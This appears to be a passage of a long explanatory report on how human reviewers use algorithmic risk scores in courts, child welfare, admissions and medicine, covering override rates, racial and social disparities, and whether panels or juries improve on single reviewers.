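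Officers could have had good reason to ignore the score. The score predicted what the admissions office would have done in the past, so no later outcome can show whether the model or the officer was right. The officers also had recommendation letters and school counselors' reports, which the models lacked. The university had introduced the scores to help busy officers decide which applications to read first and to keep strong ones from being overlooked. An officer could use a score for that purpose and then properly give it no weight in the decision.

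Lee and Alvero cite a randomized trial of student advising at Georgia State University, in which advisers worked with an algorithm's alerts. Roughly two thirds of the advisers' interventions appeared to be based on context from outside the algorithm.

### Lawyers and judges who left a tool unused

In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The lawyers had expressed strong interest in it, and in a test it predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But the lawyers used it so little that the researchers could not measure any effect on sentencing.

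In interviews, the lawyers described habits that were hard to change and doubts about whether the software would help. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked some of their information. That is a good reason to adjust a prediction, but not to ignore it. Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also reduced trust, and greater accuracy would not settle them.

This differs from the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found in people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes. Most of the defenders had barely used the software, so they had little chance to see it make any. The result is little evidence of how they would have discounted its predictions if they had looked at them, but it is a reason for agencies to be wary of relying on a staff survey to judge whether people will use a tool.

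Judges in Pennsylvania treated a sentencing tool much the same way. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". The state had adopted it to help judges find candidates for alternative sentences, and critics had warned that it would worsen racial bias, but it is unlikely to do much of either if judges ignore it.

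### Offices where staff almost never disagree

At the other extreme, an office may assign a reviewer to every case, but the reviewers hardly ever override the algorithm. Suppose a benefits office uses an algorithm to sort 10,000 unemployed people into groups that get different amounts of help, and its officers move 100 of them, or 1%, to a different group.

That rate limits how many of the algorithm's errors the review can correct. If the algorithm puts 2,000 people in the wrong group, the officers have corrected at most 100 of those errors, leaving at least 1,900 wrong decisions, or 19% of the total. An agency that presents its officers as the main safeguard against the algorithm's errors would have to explain why so many remain.

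The officers could have had a 1% override rate whether they were right or wrong to defer. If they saw only the form the algorithm used, they may have had no way to tell which 2,000 people it misplaced, and more overrides would probably have done more harm than good. But if they had clear evidence of a mistake in 500 cases, they missed at least 400. To find out which is true, an auditor needs cases with a known error that staff could have noticed, such as the miscalculated scores in Allegheny County.

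A higher rate of intervention wouldn't show that reviewers correct the algorithm's errors either. Lee and Alvero cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

#### Overrides that leave no record

The recorded rate can also miss much of what staff do. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, most of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Pretrial officers there calculate a defendant's score and make a recommendation to the judge. An officer who formally overrides the recommendation must give the court a written reason. Many officers told Riley that they also influenced the result informally, by changing what went into the score or how they presented it.

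Officers may interpret the same item differently. Virginia's tool counts a defendant as employed if he works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer said he didn't care whether the defendant had tax forms to prove it. He thought the item was really about whether the person's time was structured. A stricter officer could give the same defendant a higher score, and the records wouldn't show an override by either officer.

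Some prison staff in Catalonia who used RisCanvi, the instrument in Portela and colleagues' study, adjusted its items to fit their own opinion. An agency whose staff do this may report almost perfect agreement with the algorithm because the staff have, in effect, set the scores themselves.

Sometimes there is no score to override. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers suspected that some jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined, to avoid arranging one. Judges may then take the missing score as a sign that the defendant would not cooperate. An override rate calculated only from cases with a score leaves these defendants out.

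### Workload, blame, feedback and knowledge

There is little evidence that busy people accept whatever an algorithm recommends. Each recruiter handled about 900 applicants on average and still made exceptions. The university introduced its scores partly because applications had risen, yet its officers don't appear to have relied on them. Radiologists took about 4% longer per reading when they had the AI's predictions. A heavy workload can just as easily lead people to skip a tool, especially if they have to open it themselves.

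Fear of blame may lead judges to follow a recommendation, but it could lead doctors to depart from one. If a patient bleeds after taking an anticoagulant, the doctor who prescribed it may feel responsible, while a stroke that the drug would have prevented looks like bad luck. This could explain some of the departures from the guidelines, although it can't be tested with the estimates of treatment benefit. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of liability made radiologists unwilling to rule out disease. That fear can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, though they were reading old cases and no patient could sue them.

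Feedback doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Public defenders learn what sentences their clients receive, yet the software still predicted sentences better than they did. Recruiters could have learned within a few months that a hire had left, but they were unlikely to manage the people they hired, so somebody would have had to collect the results and show them to the recruiters.

The value of the reviewer's information, and how separate it is from the information the algorithm uses, probably explains more. The Colorado caseworkers had heard a new allegation that the score didn't use, so when they disagreed with the score, they often had a fresh reason. Radiologists had a useful clinical history, but much of their opinion came from the same X-ray that the AI had analyzed, and they couldn't tell the two sources apart. A handful of studies in different professions cannot prove that this made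 the difference, since the tasks and tools differed in many other ways.

### When software can read the notes too

Much of the private information in these studies was private only because an algorithm could not easily use it. The hospital had patients' clinical histories on file, but Agarwal and colleagues explain that CheXpert did not have them because privacy law requires someone to check such text by hand, which makes large datasets difficult to build. Language models can now read these notes, and many can also interpret images, so human reviewers may lose this advantage.

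Software already does some of this reading. Lee and Alvero report that Virginia Tech has announced an admissions process that pairs human essay readers with an AI-supported scoring system and leaves final decisions to people. Agarwal and colleagues used one language model to turn radiologists' written reports into data and another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sort participants' comments about the AI tool.

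A tool that reads the file should make smaller errors, and its errors should be more like the reviewer's. Both changes reduce the weight her opinion should get. Suppose her errors are typically 1.5 times as large as the tool's and the correlation between the two is 0.25. The formula for combining forecasts then gives her opinion 25% of the weight. If reading the file cuts the tool's typical error by a tenth and raises the correlation to 0.5, her share falls to 8%.

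A caseworker who is used to correcting a score for what the caller said may not notice when a new version uses the call transcript. Her correction was right when the score ignored the call, but now it would count the same information twice. The radiologists made this kind of mistake even though they knew exactly what the AI had seen. When a language model is given a whole case file, it is harder to tell which facts affected the result, so reviewers will find double counting harder to avoid. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to generative AI.

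A reviewer who reads the notes also relies on the judgment of whoever wrote them. A Virginia defender told Riley that if a defendant is recorded as uncooperative, the court holds it against him, even if he just didn't want to talk to the pretrial officer. A model given the same file will have the same note, but someone who was in the jail that morning might know that nobody had offered the defendant an interview.

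The reviewer's remaining advantage would then be her ability to find facts that nobody has written down. She can ask the defendant why he missed his hearing, or call the hospital to check. This takes time, and it is of little use in a bail hearing that lasts under five minutes and includes no questions to the defendant. The advantage from any one fact may also be temporary, because once she types it into the file, the next version of the tool may be able to read it.

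## Whether human review narrows or widens racial and social gaps

Human review can narrow or widen racial gaps. In Allegheny County, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white families shrank after caseworkers began seeing a risk score, and was smaller than the score alone would have produced. In an online experiment, people who saw a well-calibrated score raised it more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, which widened the gap in predicted risk.

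### Three ways that review changes a gap

Reviewers may correct a score that is biased against a group. Suppose a caseworker knows that a family's long file consists mostly of unfounded complaints, and she discounts the family's risk score for that reason. If such files are more common among Black families, her corrections will narrow the racial gap. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm would have.

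Reviewers may also add their own bias. If a judge overestimates a group's risk and averages her estimate with an accurate score, part of her error will remain in the final decision.

A reviewer whose own estimates are fair can still create a gap by following the score for some groups and not for others. In the invented example below, the score is unbiased, and two groups of 1,000 defendants have the same risks. Reviewers override 100 recommendations in each group.

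| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommends detention | 300 | 300 |
| Reviewers release against the recommendation | 80 | 20 |
| Reviewers detain against the recommendation | 20 | 80 |
| Total overrides | 100 | 100 |
| **Detained in the end** | **240** | **360** |

The override rate is 10% for both groups, yet reviewers detain 50% more people in group B than in the other group. This is an unwarranted disparity, meaning a gap that remains among people with the same underlying risk. An auditor who compared only the override rates would miss it, but counting harsh and lenient overrides separately would reveal it.

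### Following the score selectively

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found much the same pattern in an experiment that preceded their larger one. They asked 554 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate the risk that defendants would be rearrested or miss court. Each person judged 25 defendants and was randomly assigned to see a score or not. The profiles they read included the defendant's race, which the score did not use.

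Participants with the score gave exactly the same figure as the score in 40.8% of cases, for Black and white defendants alike. When they departed from it, the direction differed:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Estimate below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |
| Average departure from the score | +2.4 points | −0.2 points |

Participants therefore added 2.6 percentage points to the racial gap in predicted risk that the score alone would have produced.

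Green and Chen also compared these estimates with those of people who had not seen a score. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, participants moved about 60% of the way toward it for both races. When it was higher, they moved 68% of the way for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. Seeing a higher score raised estimates by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small practical difference that falls just short of statistical significance.

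Much of the gap seems to come from double counting. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants with more prior arrests, convictions and missed hearings. The score already included these facts, which were more common among the Black defendants. Once the analysis accounted for them, race no longer predicted which way participants departed from the score. A reviewer can therefore widen a racial gap without treating race as a reason, by adding weight for a long record that the score already includes. Race still predicted how far participants followed a score that was higher than the unaided estimate.

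Participants who saw the score averaged 0.786 points for accuracy, more than the 0.756 for those who didn't see it but less than the 0.807 for the score alone. For defendants of each race, seeing the score closed about 59% of the accuracy gap between unaided participants and the score. Even so, participants who saw it estimated the risk at above 50% for 18.3% of the Black defendants who stayed out of trouble and 9.0% of the white ones. As in the COMPAS dispute, different base rates could account for some of that difference.

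*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites Green and Chen's experiments as evidence that people show racial bias when they use algorithmic advice, and concludes that human discretion is unlikely to protect the public from harmful algorithms. That conclusion is broad, given that the experiments tested lay people who had no private information. The evidence from Allegheny County is more favorable to reviewers.

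#### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, a tendency researchers call selective adherence. In one experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were more inclined to accept a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

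A later version of the experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made the officials more careful. Both versions measured how often people accepted advice, so they provide little evidence of how much accuracy people lost.

Selective adherence needs a different remedy than the racial gap in Kentucky, which came mostly from differences between judges. Training individual judges to treat defendants alike would do little to narrow the Kentucky gap if each judge already treated them alike.

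### When leaving group membership out of the score backfires

Agencies often leave race and sex out of a score to make it fairer. If the score alone determines the decision, two people whose records differ only in race or sex will always get the same result. But Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that leaving out this information can make decisions less fair when a biased person makes them.

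Suppose that, among people with the same record, members of group B are 2 points riskier than members of group A, but a judge believes the difference is 10 points. She can use a score that ignores group membership to correct her estimate of the average risk for people with that record, but the score contains no information about the difference between the groups, so she continues to rate them 10 points apart.

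A score calculated separately for each group gives her evidence about the difference. In the simplest version of the model, her final gap is a weighted average:

final gap = w × (gap in the data) + (1 − w) × (gap she believed in)

A reviewer gives the score more weight, *w*, when it is based on more past cases and when she was less sure of her own estimate to begin with. If the score has a gap of 2 points, her initial estimate has a gap of 10 points, and *w* is 0.75, her final gap is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 points.

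| Gap between otherwise identical people | Score ignores group | Score uses group |
|---|---|---|
| Score decides alone | 0 points | 2 points |
| Biased judge decides with the score | 10 points | 4 points |

With enough past cases, the group-specific score also makes this judge more accurate, because it replaces part of a false belief with evidence. Narrowing the gap then doesn't reduce accuracy, although it would if decisions were based on the score alone.

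The model applies only to a judge who is willing to learn, not to one whose mind is made up or who is harsher toward a group for reasons other than its supposed risk. It also requires accurate data. If police arrest members of group B more readily for the same conduct, a group-specific score will reinforce the judge's exaggerated belief. The law may also forbid such a score, whatever its effects.

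#### An experiment with math scores

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea on 1,241 people recruited through Prolific, who made 14,248 guesses about how others had done on a math test. Women had done better than men on the test. Each profile gave the test-taker's age, gender and education. Participants also saw the average result of similar test-takers. For some participants, this average combined men and women, and for others it covered only the test-taker's own gender.

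Participants rated women below men with the combined average, but the difference disappeared with separate averages. These results are based on profiles weighted to match the full pool of test-takers, in which fewer women than men had a college degree.

Among men and women of the same age and education, however, participants who saw the combined average rated the two about equally, while those who saw separate averages rated women higher. Separate averages widened the gap in ratings but brought it closer to the actual gap. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the goal is accurate ratings or equal ratings for equal profiles.

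Gillis and colleagues suggest that participants misunderstood how the link between education and math performance differed between men and women. The participants do not seem to have thought that women were worse at math than men with similar profiles. The team describes these results as preliminary and reports average ratings rather than the accuracy of individual guesses. The experiment supports the warning that a blind score can leave a reviewer's mistakes uncorrected, but it is weak evidence about courts, where beliefs about race may be much harder to change than beliefs about strangers' test results.

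### The disagreement over Allegheny County

Two studies of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool seem to differ on whether staff or the algorithm narrowed racial gaps. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that staff produced smaller racial gaps in screening than the algorithm would have produced alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that introducing the algorithm reduced the racial gaps in staff decisions.

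These findings are compatible because the studies compare staff who have the tool against different baselines. Cheng and colleagues use a hypothetical office in which the algorithm decides everything, while Rittenhouse and colleagues use the real office before the tool arrived, when staff screened in reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, to about 7.6. If the algorithm alone would have produced a gap larger than 7.6 points, staff using the tool had a smaller gap than either staff or the algorithm alone.

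One explanation is that the tool and the staff corrected different mistakes. Before the tool was introduced, several of the 29 caseworkers whom Rittenhouse and colleagues could compare had especially large racial gaps in their decisions, and afterwards the caseworkers became more alike. Staff also tried to offset recommendations they thought were wrong. But a smaller gap in screening rates does not by itself show that they were right to do so, because they might have been correcting biased scores or overlooking real differences in risk.

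#### How large the change was

Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from January 2010 to September 2019. They measured the racial gap in several ways:

- **Screening, all reports.** The gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31%.
- **Screening, similar reports with the same score.** The gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.
- **Screening, children equally likely to suffer later maltreatment.** The unwarranted disparity fell from roughly 9–10 points to 6–7.
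- **Removal from home within three months.** The gap fell by 1.7 points, or 48%.

The removal estimate uses abuse reports as a comparison group, because the law required the county to investigate all of them with or without the tool. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level. A simpler comparison of neglect reports before and after the tool gives a similar drop of 1.9 points with much less uncertainty, but that drop could also reflect other changes in the county that affected Black and white families differently.

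To measure the unwarranted disparity, the researchers counted a child as maltreated if officials placed the child in foster care within six months of leaving the child at home. If officials remove Black children more readily than white children in the same danger, this measure will count some of that bias as real risk and understate the disparity.

The screening gap fell most, by 6 points (65%), among reports scored 18 to 20. Most of these reports triggered the screen-in default, which suggests that the default mattered more than the information in the score. The reduction lasted in this group, but the gap across all reports dropped sharply at first and then partly returned. A county that adopted the score without the default might see a smaller effect.

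#### Whether accuracy suffered

The table shows errors as a share of all reports for each race, so the figures are not the false positive and false negative rates used for COMPAS.

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a child removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Screened in, but no child removed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
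| Screened in, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every kind of error became less common for both races, so the smaller screening gap does not appear to have reduced accuracy. The middle row is a poor measure of wasted visits because an investigation that doesn't lead to removal may still help a family.

The gaps in errors changed much less than the gap in screening. Missed cases were about 1.5 points more common for Black children both before and after the tool was introduced. The gap in investigations without a removal fell from 5.8 points to 5.6, and the gap in those without a confirmed allegation fell from 3.1 to 2.4. Fairness therefore improved clearly if it is judged by who gets investigated, but only a little if it is judged by who bears the mistakes.

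Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract and still work with the county, although their comparison with abuse reports makes the results more credible.

### When racial and social gaps move apart

Screening is only an early step in a child welfare case. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) cites an estimate that investigators' decisions account for 81% of the unwarranted racial disparity in foster care placement, and screening for the other 19%. By that estimate, even perfect screening would leave most of the disparity.

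Eiermann studied risk scores that investigators see after a child maltreatment report has been screened in. He matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted scoring tools. The most widely used tool predicts whether officials will confirm maltreatment again within a year. A predicted risk above 50% usually leads the caseworker to look more closely and a supervisor to review the file independently.

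After the tools arrived, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children, with no significant change among white children. But they confirmed it more often among high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. The racial gap therefore narrowed while poor families faced more intervention. An agency that monitored only race would have reported a success and missed the increase among poor families.

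These figures measure how often officials confirmed maltreatment, not whether they were right. The extra cases in poor families might be maltreatment that investigators used to miss, or the result of looking harder at families who already had long records. Children were no less likely to have maltreatment confirmed again later, so there is little sign that the extra intervention protected them. Effects varied between counties, and the figures come from comparing matched cases, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

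Risk scores may also make judges more likely to incarcerate relatively poor defendants, according to Eiermann, who cites a study of hypothetical cases by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020). The study measured sentencing decisions, and because hypothetical defendants have no later behavior to compare with those decisions, there is no way to check whether the harsher sentences were more accurate.

### Telling reviewers that the tool may be biased

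An agency might try to prevent these problems by warning reviewers about bias as they decide. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 people without professional experience, half of them Black and half white. Participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose criminal records came from the COMPAS data. The researchers copied each record across races and sexes, so neither race nor sex predicted reoffending.

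Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. There was no real AI. The researchers set the recommendations to be right half the time and generated the charts at random, so nobody could have used them to make better decisions.

Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. Daish and colleagues measured bias as the average gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The average gap fell from 26.6 points to 11.1, and they concluded that the charts had made people fairer.

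This measure counts chance differences in accuracy as bias. A participant working alone judged only four candidates of each race. If she got three right in one group and two in the other, she would have a gap of 25 points even if she had no prejudice. The gap due to chance shrinks with more decisions. The last column below gives a rough estimate of this gap for completely unbiased people who are right 60% of the time.

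| | Decisions | Reported racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

The reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so they are not good evidence that participants were biased to begin with or that the charts helped. Daish and colleagues say a simulation run before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but that result is hard to reconcile with the table.

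The study also reports that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. The 45% figure has a similar problem. Half of the candidates reoffended, so if 60% of all decisions were correct, more than half of all denials must have been correct. The 45% is an average across participants, and probably reflects how the calculation treated participants who denied parole to few or no candidates.

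Participants rated the system's usability lower with the charts (65 out of 100) than without them (73), and identified which group the supposed bias harmed only 60% of the time. A fairer test would use the same number of decisions in every condition and keep the direction of each participant's gap between Black and white candidates, so that chance differences in opposite directions cancel out.

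## Choosing between one reviewer and a panel or jury

A panel or jury can be more accurate than one reviewer because its members' mistakes partly cancel out. Similar mistakes cancel less, and showing every member the same risk score makes their mistakes more similar. In an experiment with COMPAS, groups followed its predictions more often than individuals did but were not detectably more accurate.

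### The case for a jury of peers

People who live near a defendant may know things that the judge doesn't know and the risk score doesn't account for, such as that the last bus to the courthouse leaves before the afternoon hearings, or that police stop nearly everyone on a certain corner. A group also has a wider range of experience than one official. *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) quotes the Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote that excluding part of the community deprives a jury of "a perspective on human events that may have unsuspected importance".

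A decision by fellow citizens may also seem more legitimate than one by an official using a risk score. That could justify using a jury even if it predicted no better than a judge. But if jurors mostly repeat the score, their approval will make it look as though the community has checked the score.

The argument from local knowledge fits medieval juries better than modern ones. In twelfth- and thirteenth-century England, courts chose jurors from the neighborhood because neighbors already knew the facts or could find them out. Over the following centuries, juries came to rely on witnesses, and judges began telling any juror who knew something about a case to testify like any other witness. American courts now question potential jurors before a trial and usually excuse those who know the people involved.

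A witness testifies in front of the defendant, whose lawyer can challenge what she says, while a juror can repeat a rumor in the jury room without anyone outside hearing it. A neighbor who knows why a defendant missed his hearing is therefore more useful as a witness than as a panel member, and a single judge can listen to her just as well as a jury can.

A jury of strangers from the same county still has general local knowledge, such as the bus timetable. But the timetable matters for every defendant who takes the bus, so it makes more sense to collect that information once and use it to improve the score or the court's schedule than to hope that each panel includes someone who rides the bus.

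### How much averaging helps

Suppose several people estimate a defendant's risk and the court uses the average. They are equally accurate, none of them is biased, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. With *n* people, the error variance (the average squared error) is

variance for the panel = variance for one person × [r + (1 − r) / n]

The first term in the brackets comes from the part of the error that everyone shares, and it stays the same however many people join the panel. The second term comes from the part of each person's error that the others don't share, and it shrinks as the panel grows. The table shows the resulting variance, with one person's variance set at 1.

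| People on the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If one reviewer's estimates typically miss by 15 percentage points, the average of twelve such reviewers' estimates misses by about 4 points when their errors are independent, 11 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 14 points when the correlation is 0.8. Most of the gain comes from the first few reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging three estimates removes a third of the error variance, and averaging twelve removes 46%.

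People who read the same file tend to make the same mistakes. In Dressel and Farid's experiment, the majority vote of 20 workers who had all read the same few facts was only as accurate as COMPAS. If 20 people were each right 62% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 86% of the time.

#### Why the order matters

Showing everyone the score before they form an opinion raises the correlation between their errors further, because each person's estimate then contains some of the score's error. To see how large the effect can be, suppose there are twelve reviewers like the one in the earlier example. Each reviewer's typical error is 1.5 times the score's and independent of it, so her estimate alone should get 31% of the weight when combined with the score. The reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other.

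If each reviewer combines her estimate with the score in this way before the court averages their answers, the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.75.

| Procedure | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Score alone | 1.00 |
| One reviewer, who combines her estimate with the score | 0.69 |
| Twelve people who each combine their estimate with the score, then average | 0.54 |
| Twelve people who estimate without the score, then average, then combine the average with the score | 0.38 |

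Each person's estimate is more accurate once she has seen the score, so the higher correlation is not harmful in itself. The harm comes from everyone giving the score as much weight as a lone reviewer should. The average of twelve unaided estimates is much more accurate than any one of them and should get 62% of the weight, but in the third row it gets only 31%.

The gains would be smaller in a real court, where the reviewers and the algorithm rely on many of the same facts and therefore make many of the same errors. The reason for collecting estimates before anyone sees the score would still apply.

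#### Shared bias

Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares. If all twelve members of a panel overestimate a group's risk by 10 points, their average is also 10 points too high, and the average of 1,200 people like them would be too. Their agreement may make the estimate look more reliable. The bias shrinks only if the panel includes people who do not share it, or if something causes the members to judge differently.

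Panels usually talk as well as vote, so the formula is only a rough guide. Discussion can do better than averaging when one member has noticed a decisive fact and the others accept it. It can also do worse. As Sommers explains, the majority usually prevails, partly because a group spends more time on information that supports the majority's view.

### Groups that see a score

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals and groups using COMPAS. Of the 326 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 93 worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three. After practicing on eight cases and learning the outcomes, participants predicted whether six more defendants would reoffend within two years. They saw COMPAS's yes-or-no prediction from the start, and each group had to agree on an answer in an online chat.

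| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct for Black defendants | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Correct for white defendants | 62.4% | 58.7% |

The difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with groups being from 4 points worse to 9 points better than individuals.

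Working in a group led people to follow COMPAS more often (a higher "reliance level", in Guo and colleagues' terms) but did not make them better at telling when it was right ("discrimination"). Groups agreed with COMPAS 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 10 points for individuals.

Groups followed the tool more often than individuals did, and whether that helps depends on how accurate the tool is. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in Chiang and colleagues' pool, so following it more often made little difference. If groups and individuals relied in the same way on a tool that was right 70% of the time, groups would be right in about 63% of cases and individuals in 58%. With a tool that was right 40% of the time, groups would do slightly worse than individuals.

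In the chat logs, many discussions began with COMPAS's prediction, and some groups used it to settle disputes, which may explain why groups relied on it more. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The score therefore has the most influence in cases that divide the panel, which may be where a second look at the file would help most.

Groups sometimes rejected COMPAS predictions, and when they were right to do so, they were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8). Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups tended to overrule a prediction when one member felt strongly that it was wrong and to accept it when everyone was unsure.

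#### Whether the groups were fairer

Individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants than for white defendants, while groups were 2 points less accurate. The gap was smaller for groups mostly because they made better predictions for Black defendants than individuals did, but also because they were somewhat less accurate for white defendants.

This was the only significant difference among the study's three main measures of fair decisions, and it would not stay significant after a standard correction for testing three measures. Black and white defendants in the experiment were equally likely to reoffend, yet individuals and groups both predicted reoffending 8 to 9 percentage points more often for Black defendants. The gap in false positive rates was 19 points for individuals and 12 for groups, but that difference could also be due to chance.

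The comparison was not perfectly random either. Of the 93 people who worked alone, 22 were meant to join a group that never formed, and 43 of the 92 groups had only two members because someone dropped out. The experiment therefore gives some reason to hope that discussion narrows racial gaps in accuracy, but not enough for a court to rely on it.

#### Talking before or after the advice

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues varied when teams saw a machine's advice. Master's students worked on 19 logic puzzles with a simulated AI system that was right on 13 of them. Everyone first wrote down an answer alone. Some teams of four then discussed the puzzle for a minute and chose an answer before seeing the advice, while others saw the advice first and then had two minutes to talk.

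Teams that saw the AI's advice before talking raised their accuracy on the puzzles from 58% to 79%. Teams that talked first went from 50% to 58% through discussion alone, then to 75% after seeing the advice, so they finished lower but improved slightly more. They were misled by wrong advice less often than the other teams, but also rejected more good advice.

The paper reports these numbers for only six teams, although its error counts imply seven. The teams that talked first also had half as long to consider the advice. The experiment therefore cannot show which order is better.

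Students working alone with the AI were right 69% of the time, less often than the teams. This looks more encouraging for panels than the COMPAS experiment, but a panel's advantage on logic puzzles may be a poor guide to its advantage in judging risk. Members of a parole panel can't prove to each other that a prisoner will stay out of trouble, as they could prove the answer to a puzzle.

#### A chatbot that argues against the score

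Having someone argue the opposite case can stop a group from agreeing too quickly. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, used a chatbot for this. They asked 120 groups to predict whether eight defendants would reoffend, with advice from a deliberately flawed model. Its training data left out Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offenses. In the experiment, the model was right 37.5% of the time for such defendants and 62.5% of the time for the others.

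Members first made their own predictions, then saw the model's, discussed the case and voted. The chatbot argued against the model's prediction in some groups and against the group's initial majority in others. It either asked three critical questions at the start or took part throughout.

Only the chatbot that argued against the model throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six percentage points. Given the margin of error, the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice that amount, and testing four versions creates nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one false positive. The improvement also came mainly in cases like those in the model's training data. It did not reliably extend to the Black defendants left out of that data, the cases in which groups had most reason to doubt the model.

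Members of the most accurate groups, which had a chatbot, gave their own performance the lowest ratings in the experiment. They also found their teammates' information less useful than members of groups without a chatbot did. An agency that chose a procedure by asking its panels which one they liked might therefore have rejected the most accurate one.

The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. It sometimes repeated itself, and some groups mocked or ignored it. A newer model would probably be more persuasive, but if it were instructed to oppose every recommendation, it would also be more persuasive against the correct ones.

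#### Giving the score a vote

Another option is to make the algorithm a member of the panel. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) formed ten committees, each with two English teachers and an AI system, to rank student essays. Each member studied the essays alone, presented a ranking, answered questions and then voted. The teachers valued the AI's opinion and thought it could make the result more objective, but the AI played a secondary role because it could not take their arguments into account or help move the discussion forward. This finding may be partly out of date, since current language models can follow a discussion much better.

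The study did not measure whether the rankings improved. Giving the score a vote is also a crude way to weight it, because its influence would depend on the number of people voting and not on its accuracy. On a panel of two people and the score, the score would decide every yes-or-no case in which the people disagreed, much as it did for the groups that used COMPAS to break ties. Alongside twelve jurors, it would hardly ever change the outcome.

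### Who is on the panel

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that reviewers share, so choosing people who differ from one another might help more than adding similar ones. Sommers tested this with 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. He recruited most of the jurors while they were on jury duty. Fourteen juries were all white, and fifteen had four white and two Black members. He included two Black members rather than one because someone alone in a minority is more likely to stay quiet or give in.

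The juries watched a 30-minute summary of a real trial in which prosecutors accused a Black man of sexual assault. Mixed juries discussed it more thoroughly:

| | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 51 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Case facts mentioned, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The Black jurors' own contributions explain only part of this. White jurors raised more facts and made fewer errors when they served on a mixed jury. Before discussion began, about 34% of white jurors on mixed juries privately favored a guilty verdict, compared with 51% of jurors on all-white juries and 23% of Black jurors.

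Jurors' estimates of the chance that the defendant was guilty also averaged about 10 points lower on mixed juries. Roughly half of that difference came from replacing two white members with two Black members, and the other half came from the four remaining white members, who gave lower estimates than white jurors on all-white juries. A panel's composition can therefore change its members' judgments as well as the mix of opinions. Sommers suggests that white jurors on mixed juries were more concerned about avoiding prejudice, but he did not measure this directly.

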